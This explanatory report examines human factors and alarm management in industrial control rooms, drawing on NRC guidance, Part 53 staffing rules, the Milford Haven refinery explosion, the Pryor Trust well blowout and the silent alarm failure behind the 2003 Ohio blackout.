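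The NRC commissioned the 2020 review to find out whether its staff could judge an adaptive system if an applicant proposed one. The review found that the existing rules were adequate for monitoring the automation, detecting its failures and most of the validation test, but not for deciding whether a trigger, a threshold or the number of arrangements was acceptable. Validation is also difficult because testers normally list the operator's main tasks for each scenario, and in an adaptive system that list changes during the scenario. The gaps Higgins and O'Hara reported were in guidance they had helped write, NUREG-0711.

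### What happens to crews when automation increases

If more automation made crews worse at handling its failures, designers would have to trade everyday performance against safety in an emergency.

In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 laboratory experiments from several fields. As the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine work and their workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, those who had been relying on more of it did worse, and they had been less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions, which a computer-based procedure does when it proposes each step.

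Skraaning and Jamieson looked for the same trade-off with licensed operators in the nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway, but did not find it. They also tested displays that show what the automation is doing, and reported some performance benefits.

Several differences between the laboratory and the simulator could explain the disagreement. Licensed operators have years of training, while laboratory volunteers may have had an hour or two with the task. Operators also work in crews. Joe and colleagues cite research in which members of successful nuclear crews watched one another's actions, backed each other up and questioned improper procedures, so the crew could catch one person's lapse. Most plant processes move more slowly than a laboratory game, and operators can use other readings in the control room to discover that a controller has failed. A plant's automation is also divided into many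 parts, and the rest keep working when one fails.

Other explanations are less reassuring. Licensed crews are scarce and expensive, so simulator studies tend to be small and can miss a real effect. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which may keep them more alert than they would be on a quiet night shift. The Halden results are a good reason not to assume that the laboratory trade-off holds in every plant, but they don't show that trained crews are immune to it. To learn how a particular system affects its operators, a designer still has to test that system with crews, including when it fails.

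### When the instruments degrade

A digital control room depends on sensors, computers, networks and screens, and a fault in any of them can change what the operators see. The same sensor may feed a display, an alarm and an automatic controller, so one wrong reading can cause the controller to act wrongly and also make that action look reasonable on the screen.

NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance* (2025) traces how instrument faults affect the screens and, through them, the operators. In one example, a failed sensor could affect an operator's judgement of a low water level in the pressuriser. In another, certain faults in the valve controller of a digital feedwater system end automatic control of the main feedwater valve, so an operator has to regulate the flow by hand. The operator may have to manage this unplanned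 handover with readings from the system that has just failed.

Operators can tell when readings are missing, as they could at Forsmark. A believable wrong reading is more dangerous because they have no reason to look for another source. NUREG-0700 has therefore included rules on degraded instruments since July 2020. Under these rules, displays should mark data that is invalid or that the system has not checked, identify its source, and show that the screen itself is working. The system should raise an alarm when part of it fails, give the cause, and help the crew switch to a backup.

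The 2025 document, first drafted in 2010, explains where those rules came from. It draws on standards, published experiments and past failures. It is a sound basis for deciding what a display should show, but following the rules doesn't prove that a tired crew will notice the mark beside a bad number.

### Smaller crews and the rules of 2026

Companies that design small and advanced reactors want to run them with fewer people, sometimes with one crew for several units or with operators far from the reactor. The older rules set minimum numbers of licensed operators, and a plant must apply for an exemption to use fewer. Part 53, an optional licensing framework, replaces the fixed numbers with a staffing plan. The NRC finalised it in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April, according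 to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

Part 53 classifies plants by whether their safety depends on people. A plant qualifies as "self-reliant" under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* only if it can meet its safety limits in the accidents analysed without human action. Its safety features must also withstand credible human errors, including both wrong actions and failures to act. These features can rely on physics, such as a reaction that slows as the fuel heats up, or on engineered protection against interference. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent", and its safety case may count on operators.

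At a self-reliant plant, an operator should therefore be unable to repeat the mistake of 1979. But the test covers only errors and failures that analysts consider credible, and they may not foresee a combined fire and flood like the one at Vandellòs. If a self-reliant plant had an accident that the analysis did not cover, its crew might have less equipment to work with, and nobody would have assumed that they had practised.

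Some duties apply to both classes. Designers must state how they divide safety functions among people, automation and the plant's natural properties. This step was guidance in NUREG-0711 and is now law for these plants. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* also requires a direct indication of whether a relief valve is open or closed, which the lamp at Three Mile Island did not give. Licensed operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location", a phrase that doesn't specify a control room beside the reactor.

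The staffing plan must describe how on-shift operators will get help from a qualified engineer when they face a situation outside their procedures and training. An interaction-dependent plant must justify its staff numbers and positions with human factors analysis. A self-reliant plant needs enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for them at all times. The rule sets no limit on how many reactors one person may watch, so the NRC will judge the number when it approves each plan.

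A self-reliant plant also has a different kind of operator, who works under a general licence granted by the regulation itself (eCFR). The plant trains and examines these operators through NRC-approved programmes. The regulation requires that they can receive plant data, send out maintenance staff promptly and put the emergency plan into effect, all of which they might do from a distance.

Part 53, as published in the eCFR, also gives automation more freedom during normal operation. A licensed person must usually monitor the plant while anyone operates equipment that could affect the reactor's power, but Part 53 waives that rule while the plant is following demand automatically. The plant may therefore raise and lower its output without a licensed person supervising each change, though someone must still be responsible for it. Joe and colleagues make the same distinction in their review,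 where automation may have authority to act but people keep the responsibility.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed a separate Part 57 for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts and may arrive at remote sites in containers. The proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), includes its own subpart on operator licensing and human factors, and a presidential order requires the final rule by 23 November. In July the agency proposed further revisions to Part 53 and the older rules. Its chairman expected the commission to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

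Another rule, finalised in October, lets applicants use test data from reactors that the government has demonstrated. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must identify any difference between the demonstrated plant and their own that could affect safety. A smaller control-room crew or an operator working farther from the reactor could be such a difference, even if the reactors were identical.

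## Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms

On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, and they did not respond to the one that warned of it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident, which engineers still use to explain why control rooms need limits on their alarms.

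### From the storm to the explosion

Lightning started a fire in the crude oil unit, where crude oil is first separated into its parts. According to *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper by the safety consultancy exida that draws on HSE's investigation report, the control-room operators had to call out the fire brigade and shut down that unit while keeping the catalytic cracking unit running. The cracking unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products and separates these in a row of columns. The first column, the deethaniser, feeds the second, the debutaniser.

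The disturbance cut off the flow into the deethaniser. Levels fell in both columns, and automatic controls shut their outlet valves to keep some liquid inside. When the operators restored the flow, the debutaniser began to refill. Its outlet valve stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Fifteen years earlier, operators at Three Mile Island had also relied on a false indication of a valve's position.

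The debutaniser filled with liquid, and a relief valve released the excess into the pipes that lead to the flare, where a refinery burns unwanted gas. A vessel called a knock-out drum catches any liquid on the way. The venting lasted so long that the drum overfilled. A pipe leading out of it broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

The drum had a high-level alarm, but by the time operators needed it, they had faced what HSE describes as a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes, 275 alarms arrived, one every 2.4 seconds on average, which is barely enough time to read one. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, allows an operator about ten minutes for each alarm to assess the situation, act, and see the reading start to recover. At that rate, one person would need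 about 46 hours to handle all 275. Many of the alarms probably needed no action, but the operators had to read them to find out.

The number of alarms explains the last stage of the accident better than the earlier ones. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance of equipment and instruments, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The screens also gave no overview of the process. According to exida, the operators did not realise that nothing was flowing from the debutaniser to the next column. A screen comparing the flow into and out of each column could have shown them this well before the drum filled.

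### What deserves an alarm

Three documents now guide most alarm systems in process plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. The third, *Alarm Systems* (Publication 191, fourth edition, 2024) from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), is guidance without mandatory requirements. European Union law also requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to cover alarm management in their safety management systems.

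Under IEC 62682, a signal counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by a company that sells control systems and alarm services, gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not be alarms. An operator who has just stopped a pump on purpose does not need to be told that it stopped. If the pump stops unexpectedly and someone must start another, the operator needs an alarm, preferably one that identifies the problem.

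EEMUA's fourth edition separates alerts, events and prompts from alarms. Broadly, an alert is information that can wait, an event is an entry in a log, and a prompt is a request for the operator to take the next step in a normal procedure. Sorting messages this way keeps the information available without sounding an alarm for every message.

Until the 1970s, each alarm in a control room needed its own place on a panel, and engineers had to justify its cost, which limited the number of alarms. In a computerised control room, as ABB points out, an engineer can add an alarm with a click at almost no cost. But each added alarm gives the operator one more message to read when the plant is in trouble.

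### Priority and rationalisation

When several alarms are active, their priority indicates which one to deal with first. Under IEC 62682, priority depends on how serious the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them. That time starts when the alarm sounds and ends when the protection system operates or the damage occurs.

Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80 per cent and an automatic trip at 95 per cent, and the operator needs ten minutes to respond to the alarm. If the level rises by 1 percentage point a minute, the operator has 15 minutes, which is enough. If it rises by 3 points a minute, the operator has only five. Giving the alarm a higher priority would not create more time, so the designer has to set the alarm lower, slow the filling, or leave the job to automation.

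EEMUA offers several ways to set priorities, including a matrix that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available. The usual target is about 80 per cent low-priority alarms, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. ABB adds a top level that should hold less than 1 per cent. If most alarms carry the highest priority, operators can't use priority to choose between them.

Rationalisation is a systematic review of every existing or proposed alarm, to decide whether it should exist and record why. For each alarm, a team of engineers and experienced operators writes down its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the time available to respond, the correct response and the priority. If nobody can name a response, the signal isn't an alarm. The results go into a master database, which ABB says can also preserve the knowledge of an ageing workforce.

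A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants may start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often. If the alarm priorities are badly distributed, it recommends reviewing all the alarms, because changing priorities one at a time can make matters worse. The team can apply its proposed changes to the alarm log from the past month or year to estimate how many alarms would have remained.

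### Deadband, delay, shelving and suppression

Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. If a tank's level fluctuates between 79.5 and 80.5 per cent, an alarm set at 80 per cent can sound again and again. A deadband prevents this by requiring the reading to move back past the limit by a set amount before the alarm clears. With a deadband of 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds at 80 per cent and clears only below 78 per cent, so the fluctuation produces one alarm.

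With a delay, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed beyond its limit for a set time, which filters out brief spikes. A 30-second delay also leaves the operator 30 seconds less to respond, which hardly matters when half an hour is available but could matter a great deal when there are only two minutes.

Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm temporarily, for example while a faulty sensor awaits repair. The system should bring the alarm back after a set time, because a busy operator may forget it. The next shift also needs to know which alarms are shelved.

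Suppression by plant state automatically hides an alarm under conditions in which engineers have decided it has no meaning. For example, a low-flow alarm is useful when a pump should be running but not when the pump is off for maintenance. EEMUA's guide includes an example hazard study for suppression, in which a team goes through the plant's operating modes and reviews each alarm it plans to hide.

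Suppression also depends on accurate data about the plant's state. At Milford Haven, the system showed a shut valve as open. A suppression rule that relies on a false signal like that can hide the alarms that would have exposed the fault.

### Target rates and what they miss

The IChemE Safety Centre's targets come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA's guide. They apply to each operator's console in a large plant with a central control room, and other sites need to adjust them.

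| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for about a day or longer | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 times the rate that marks the start of a flood.

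One person cannot deal with even ten alarms in ten minutes if each needs a ten-minute response. Operators can cope only if some of the alarms share a cause or can wait. An alarm system that reaches the threshold has therefore clearly failed, and a lower rate may still be too high.

Averages can also hide a long flood. Operators have little need for alarms when the plant is stable, and the IChemE Safety Centre says most alarm systems fail during an upset. Five hours of flood is 0.7 per cent of a 30-day month, so a refinery could have a flood as long as Milford Haven's and still meet the 1 per cent target. Plants need to examine each flood as well as track monthly figures.

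### One pump trip, thirty alarms

In an invented example that combines these methods, a pump feeding a distillation column trips, and the operator receives thirty alarms in five minutes, or one every ten seconds. The engineers then revise the alarm system in five steps.

| Change | Alarms removed | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Log status changes such as "motor off" as events | 6 | 24 |
| Add a deadband and a short delay to a flow signal that crossed its limit eight times | 7 | 17 |
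| Combine alarms from sensors that measure the same thing | 4 | 13 |
| Suppress low pressures and flows that always follow when this pump stops | 8 | 5 |
| Let the operator shelve two alarms from a faulty vibration sensor | 2 | 3 |

The first remaining alarm signals that the column has lost its feed. The operator has 15 minutes to start the standby pump, so it gets high priority. The second signals that the level in the column is falling, and the operator has half an hour to reduce the outflow. The third signals that a product drum will run low in two hours. If the standby pump starts in time, the other two problems will probably correct themselves.

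The operator had to work out that thirty alarms came from one failure. If there are only three, the most urgent one points to the action that deals with the other two. If the column could run dry in three minutes instead of fifteen, no arrangement of alarms would help, and the standby pump should start automatically.

The fourth step is the riskiest, because the eight alarms it hides are all true. The system must restore them once the standby pump starts. If they stay hidden and the pump runs without delivering flow, the operator may think the problem is solved while the column continues to empty.

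### Results in real plants

ABB reports that a rationalisation programme at a gas processing plant in Egypt cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes. Unplanned shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year, and the company estimates that the gain in production was worth 2 million US dollars a year. ABB led the programme and sells such services, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new alarms from that of any other improvements made at the same time. If the figures are averages, the plant still had about eight times the target rate afterwards. But the drop is so large that better alarm design probably accounts for much of it.

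Removing bad alarms one by one seems to work better for normal running than for alarm floods. A large upset can set off hundreds of alarms that are each well designed and correct. exida cites a study by Reising and Montgomery, who concluded that plants would also need more sophisticated methods for floods, such as suppressing alarms or using alarms that change with conditions.

Software may be able to help by grouping alarms and suggesting their common cause. EEMUA's fourth edition has an appendix on such methods. Pattern recognition can compare the current alarms with those that known faults produce, so the thirty alarms in the example could appear as one message about a feed pump. A neural network can learn these patterns from examples. Model-based reasoning compares the plant's readings with a model's predictions, and in principle it could have detected that liquid was entering the debutaniser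 but not leaving.

These methods differ most when a fault is new. Software that learns from past alarm floods has few relevant examples to use, and it may match the new fault to a familiar one. A model of the plant doesn't need an earlier example, but it must represent the plant well and receive accurate readings. Either way, an operator who accepts a wrong explanation may stop looking for the right one. Tests of these tools should therefore measure whether crews find the cause sooner, and include floods that the software explains wrongly.

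### Pryor Trust, 2018: the drillers turned every alarm off

On 22 January 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the rig's alarm system had been off.

The crew had been "tripping", or pulling the drill pipe out of the well. According to CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), the well had two barriers against a blowout. The first was the weight of the drilling mud, which should have kept gas from entering the well. The second was the crew, who had to notice any gas coming in and close the blowout preventer, a stack of devices that seals the top of the well.

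Gas entered the well undetected for 14 hours. Incoming gas pushes mud out of a well, which raises the volume of mud in the tanks at the surface. According to JPT, an oil industry journal, drillers on both the day and night shifts missed these rises or did not respond to them. An unusual arrangement of the equipment had made the readings confusing, and workers skipped most of the checks that would have shown whether the well was flowing. When the crew tried to close the blowout preventer after the fire started, it failed because the fire had burned its hydraulic hoses.

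The drillers could have changed the alarm limits, silenced individual alarms, or switched off the horn and kept the warning lights. Instead they deactivated the whole system, including the lights, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* on a recommendation to Pason Systems, the equipment supplier. This hid even alarms for conditions that had not yet occurred, whereas shelving would have hidden only selected alarms for a limited time.

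Nobody knows why they did it. CSB suggests they may have done so because the settings suited drilling and seemed irrelevant or annoying during other work. It analyzed the data and found that most alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout would have been unrelated to the gas. The investigators concluded that the system would not have effectively alerted the driller to the coming blowout even if it had been on.

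The five deaths therefore can't be blamed only on the decision to switch off the alarms. The drillers may have switched them all off because too many were irrelevant, which left them with no automatic warning of a real problem. A rule against switching off the system would have kept the irrelevant alarms sounding without giving the drillers much useful information. They needed alarms designed for tripping, with limits that would pick out incoming gas.

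The CSB's recommendations deal with both parts of the problem. According to its *Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB asked the drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI, to rationalise its alarms and specify which ones it needs for drilling, tripping, circulating mud and working with no pipe in the well. It also asked Pason to give its customers the alarm limits, the alarm log, and a record of whether the horn and the system were on. With that information, a company could find out that its crews were working without alarms and ask why.

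The International Association of Drilling Contractors has since led the writing of industry alarm guidance, which covers alarms that change with the operating mode. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2025) closed the recommendation to the association in May 2025 and rated its work as exceeding what the board had asked for. Rigs still have to apply the guidance.

### Why an alarm earns limited credit

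Engineers protect a hazardous process with several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can still work. A layer can be a relief valve, an automatic trip, or an operator's response to an alarm. To judge whether the layers are enough, analysts estimate how often each would fail when needed.

An operator's response to an alarm can fail in many ways. A sensor must detect the problem, and the control system must raise the alarm. As exida describes it, the operator must then detect the alarm, diagnose the situation and respond. If each of those three human steps succeeded 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the response would fail about one time in eleven even if the equipment worked perfectly.

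Analysts commonly assume that a trained operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. If a tank would start to overfill once every ten years, the alarm and operator would reduce the expected rate of overflows to once in a hundred years. Adding an automatic trip that fails one time in a hundred would reduce it to once in 10,000 years. This calculation holds only if the operator's response and the trip fail independently. If the alarm and the trip use the same sensor, one fault can disable both.

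The estimate also assumes that the operator has enough time and isn't already overwhelmed. A flood of alarms makes a missed alarm much more likely, and floods tend to come during upsets in which the alarm matters. An analyst who gives the drum alarm at Milford Haven a tenfold credit is assuming conditions that did not exist that day. EEMUA's guide therefore has a separate category of "highly managed" alarms, which includes those that serve as a layer of protection. Plants need to test these alarms, train operators to respond to them, and keep them from getting lost among the others.

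IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from an association of oil and gas producers, goes further and says, drawing on the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island, that plant safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. This rule is sensible where automatic protection is practical. Alarms are still useful, because an operator who responds early can prevent a shutdown, and automatic protection also fails.

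At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a faulty gauge on a fuel tank prevented the high-level alarm from sounding. An independent switch should have raised a second alarm and stopped the flow automatically, but it did neither. The tank overflowed, and the resulting fire caused about £1 billion in losses. No operator ignored an alarm, and better alarm priorities would not have helped. The alarm, the switch and the instruments they relied on needed regular testing.

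For Milford Haven, IChemE recommends a documented response for every alarm and few enough alarms for one operator to monitor. It also recommends that flare drums have a critical high-level signal that promptly triggers liquid removal fast enough to prevent overfilling. If that removal starts automatically, it doesn't depend on an operator finding one alarm among 275.

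## Ohio, 2003: the alarm system fails without notice

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the last valid alarm reached the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio. The alarm program then stopped working, and the operators didn't know. Over the next two hours the company lost one transmission line after another, until the failures spread and cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had more alarms than they could read, FirstEnergy's operators had none for 112 minutes. Bainbridge had worried about this kind of silent failure twenty years earlier.

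The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on recorded telephone calls, computer records and simulations of the grid. NERC, the industry body that writes North America's rules for running the grid, published its own findings in July 2004.

### An afternoon without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators relied on an energy management system, a set of computers that gathers readings from substations, shows them on screens and raises an alarm when a breaker opens or a reading passes its limit. Air conditioning had pushed up demand on that hot day. At 13:31 a large generating unit near Cleveland shut down, so the city needed more power from distant plants.

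| Time | Grid and computers | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm; the alarm program stalls soon afterwards | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring company calls at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over | An automatic message goes to the computer staff only |
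| 14:54 | The backup fails | Screens slow down and some chart recorders draw flat lines |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays disconnected | Nobody notices |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the first server; alarms remain dead | Nobody tells the operators |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays disconnected | Power stations start calling about disturbances |
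| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator reports that the computers aren't updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins | |

FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to the first three lines to fail. None of the three was loaded beyond its emergency limit, and Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44 per cent of its limit when it failed. Each failure pushed power onto the remaining lines, including a network of smaller ones around Akron and Cleveland, sixteen of which eventually failed too.

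A protective relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line even though nothing was touching it. The line's current was so high and its voltage so low that the relay responded as it would to a short circuit. Within minutes, lines and power stations across the region disconnected automatically, faster than any operator could respond. The same thing happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### Two processes writing at once

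FirstEnergy used a system called XA/21, made by a division of General Electric (GE). According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault in roughly a million lines of alarm code. The error occurred only when two events coincided within milliseconds, so the engineers could reproduce it only by adding delays to slow the program down.

A control computer runs many processes at the same time, and some of them share data. Normally, a process locks shared data before changing it, so that others have to wait. At FirstEnergy, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once and corrupt it. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process gets there first. For example, if each entry in a list gives the location of the next one, two processes altering the list together can make an entry lead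 back to an earlier one. A program searching for the end of the list will then go round it forever. FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck in an endless loop of some kind, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the space set aside for them.

The backup server was meant to take over if a machine broke down, but it took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed thirteen minutes later. The alarm program was still frozen after the restart at 15:08. Clearing the fault required a "cold" restart of the whole system. When the operators finally reported the problem that afternoon, they decided against a cold restart because it would have taken away the functions they still had. The company carried it out early the next morning.

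A GE manager told The Register that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed. He said makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on building reliable software. Both could be right, since better design might prevent a fault that testing would miss. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that alarms had failed before in other ways, so the company could have prepared for a loss of alarms without foreseeing this bug.

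### Why silence looked normal

Operators learn to treat the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong. NERC points out that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived during that period, so their absence was a clue that the alarm system had failed. But nobody had the job of counting alarms, and operators busy with other work can easily miss that alarms have stopped.

The rest of the system also appeared to be working. It kept collecting correct readings, and the screens could still show which breakers were open. But to find a lost line, an operator had to search through many separate displays, with no particular reason to look. For part of the afternoon, a screen that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take 59 seconds. The room also had no map board, the wall diagram that many control rooms use to show the network's lines and plants at a glance.

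Two phone calls from American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, should have alerted FirstEnergy to the problem. AEP first called at 14:32 to ask about the line's brief disconnection. The line had reconnected by then, so FirstEnergy's breaker display probably looked normal, and there was no alarm or log entry to show what had happened. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming that its relay had operated. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and therefore saw no problem. Misled by the lack of alarms, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own relay's record as a fluke, although its equipment was working.

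The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times after 15:30 about disturbances on its grid connection. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line fault but named the wrong line. FirstEnergy's screen showed power flowing on that line, which added to the confusion. As late as 15:56, an operator thought AEP must be the company losing equipment.

No one had received all of these clues. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those who watched the lines. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and staff arriving at a shift change got no systematic briefing. The computer staff had known about the server trouble since 14:41 but hadn't told the operators, and didn't know that the alarms had failed.

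NERC says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected the alarm program. The Task Force dates the first clear evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised a computer problem to 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about lost alarms, but he may have written it later.

### The regional coordinator's broken model

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was also supposed to be watching FirstEnergy's grid. It was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy and other companies, responsible for monitoring their grids as a group and warning them of trouble. FirstEnergy's computers kept sending MISO accurate data all afternoon.

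MISO's main tool was a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of a whole grid from measurements at some of its points. It needs a model of which lines are connected. Suppose the meters at a substation show 500 MW coming in and 300 and 190 MW going out on two lines. The program adjusts the figures slightly until they balance. But if the model still includes a third outgoing line that has disconnected, the program may calculate that this line should be carrying 150 MW. Small adjustments can't reconcile that with the meters, so the program either finds no solution or gives one with a large error.

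Operators need the solution to run contingency analysis, which removes one line or power station at a time from the model and checks whether the rest would become overloaded. The grid is supposed to be able to lose any one of them safely.

At about 12:15, MISO's estimator produced a bad result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model by 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. A colleague discovered this at about 14:40. The program then failed again, because another line had disconnected at 14:02 in an area that another coordinator, PJM, supervised. When an engineer asked about this line at 15:09, a MISO operator wrongly told him that it was in service. Twenty minutes later, they called PJM to check. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41,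 as FirstEnergy was losing its third major line, and automatic runs resumed at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. Another MISO tool relied on reports of line outages that companies didn't have to update immediately. According to NERC, with current data that tool could have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. MISO called FirstEnergy with that warning at 15:36, four minutes after Hanna–Juniper had failed.

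FirstEnergy had its own estimator and contingency analysis. Its staff had to run the analysis manually because the automatic version had been causing problems since 1995. The investigators found no sign that anyone consulted the analysis that afternoon.

### How much demand they needed to cut

When lines are overloaded and there isn't enough generation in the right place to relieve them, operators can shed load, which means cutting off some customers to protect the rest. Investigators used computer models to estimate how much load FirstEnergy would have had to shed around Cleveland and Akron.

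| Time of the cut | Amount | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | 500 MW | Might not have saved Star–South Canton, but would have kept Sammis–Star connected | Task Force |
| Before 16:06 | 1,500 MW | Would have reduced the load on Sammis–Star from 120 to 101 per cent of its limit and averted the blackout | Task Force |
| After Star–South Canton failed at 15:41 | 2,000 MW | Could have halted the cascade in north-eastern Ohio | NERC |
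| After equipment failed at an Akron substation at 15:59 | 2,500 MW | Could have halted the cascade in north-eastern Ohio | NERC |

The two investigations give different amounts, and the Task Force also says that by 15:46 even a large cut may have been too late to help, so its 1,500 MW is better read as a minimum than a precise threshold. NERC adds that inaccurate data on demand and generators made the events hard to simulate. Both sets of figures support acting early, because the required cut grew as more lines failed. Even 1,500 MW was only an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, and less than 3 per cent of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually cut off.

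Restoring the lost lines was a less certain option. NERC suggests that informed operators could have considered reconnecting Harding–Chamberlin as an emergency measure, but the Task Force thought reconnecting it was unlikely to work because the trees were still there.

### Authority the operators didn't use

Under NERC's policies in 2003, operators at FirstEnergy and the coordinators had the authority and the responsibility to cut off customers to protect the grid. They didn't, mainly because they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system. At most 20 minutes then remained to choose and carry out a cut.

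Even well-informed operators would have faced a difficult decision. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 15:05, every remaining major line was still within its normal limit, but one more failure would overload part of the grid. NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to remove that danger, and the company lacked enough generation in the right places to do it. Its operators might therefore have had to cut power to part of a city on the basis of a calculation, while no line was overloaded. The Hanna–Juniper line failed 27 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin.

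FirstEnergy's operators also had few practical ways to cut demand quickly. They could disconnect only a few groups of customers by remote control. The company's plan for cutting demand was meant for generation shortages, when a company rotates cuts among districts, and it involved sending staff out to operate switches. There was no automatic load shedding for low voltage. The operators had learned on the job and had never practised handling a major emergency on a simulator. The company had no specific criteria for declaring a major emergency.

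The neighbouring companies first tried a milder procedure that reduces scheduled power sales between companies and usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM for a 350 MW reduction. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators stopped to confirm why AEP needed so much. The line failed while they were discussing the request. Later analysis found that the reduction would barely have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

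MISO's authority was unclear in practice. The Task Force says in one place that reliability coordinators could order load shedding, and in another that MISO lacked both clear authority and the ability to take the necessary action. NERC found that coordinators and companies interpreted their responsibilities differently.

### From permission to duty

NERC had no legal power to enforce its policies in 2003. The Task Force's first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress authorized them in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007.

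One of these standards, TOP-001, now requires the company that operates a transmission network to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. A power station or distribution company that is instructed must obey unless it physically cannot or obeying would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The transmission company must also ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. On the afternoon of the blackout, this rule would have required a new assessment before or soon after the first major line failed, whether or not an alarm had sounded.

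Another standard, EOP-011, requires emergency plans to include load shedding that operators can carry out in time to deal with the emergency. FirstEnergy's plan to send people out to switches would have been hard to defend under that rule. The standards still leave the operator to judge when a threatened overload justifies cutting off customers' power, and a legal duty to act doesn't help an operator who believes the grid is healthy.

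### Making a dead alarm system announce itself

The usual protection against a silent failure is a watchdog, a separate device or program that checks for a regular signal from the one it monitors. If the signal doesn't arrive on time, the watchdog raises its own alarm. It must use a different route, because an alarm program that has stopped working can't report its own failure.

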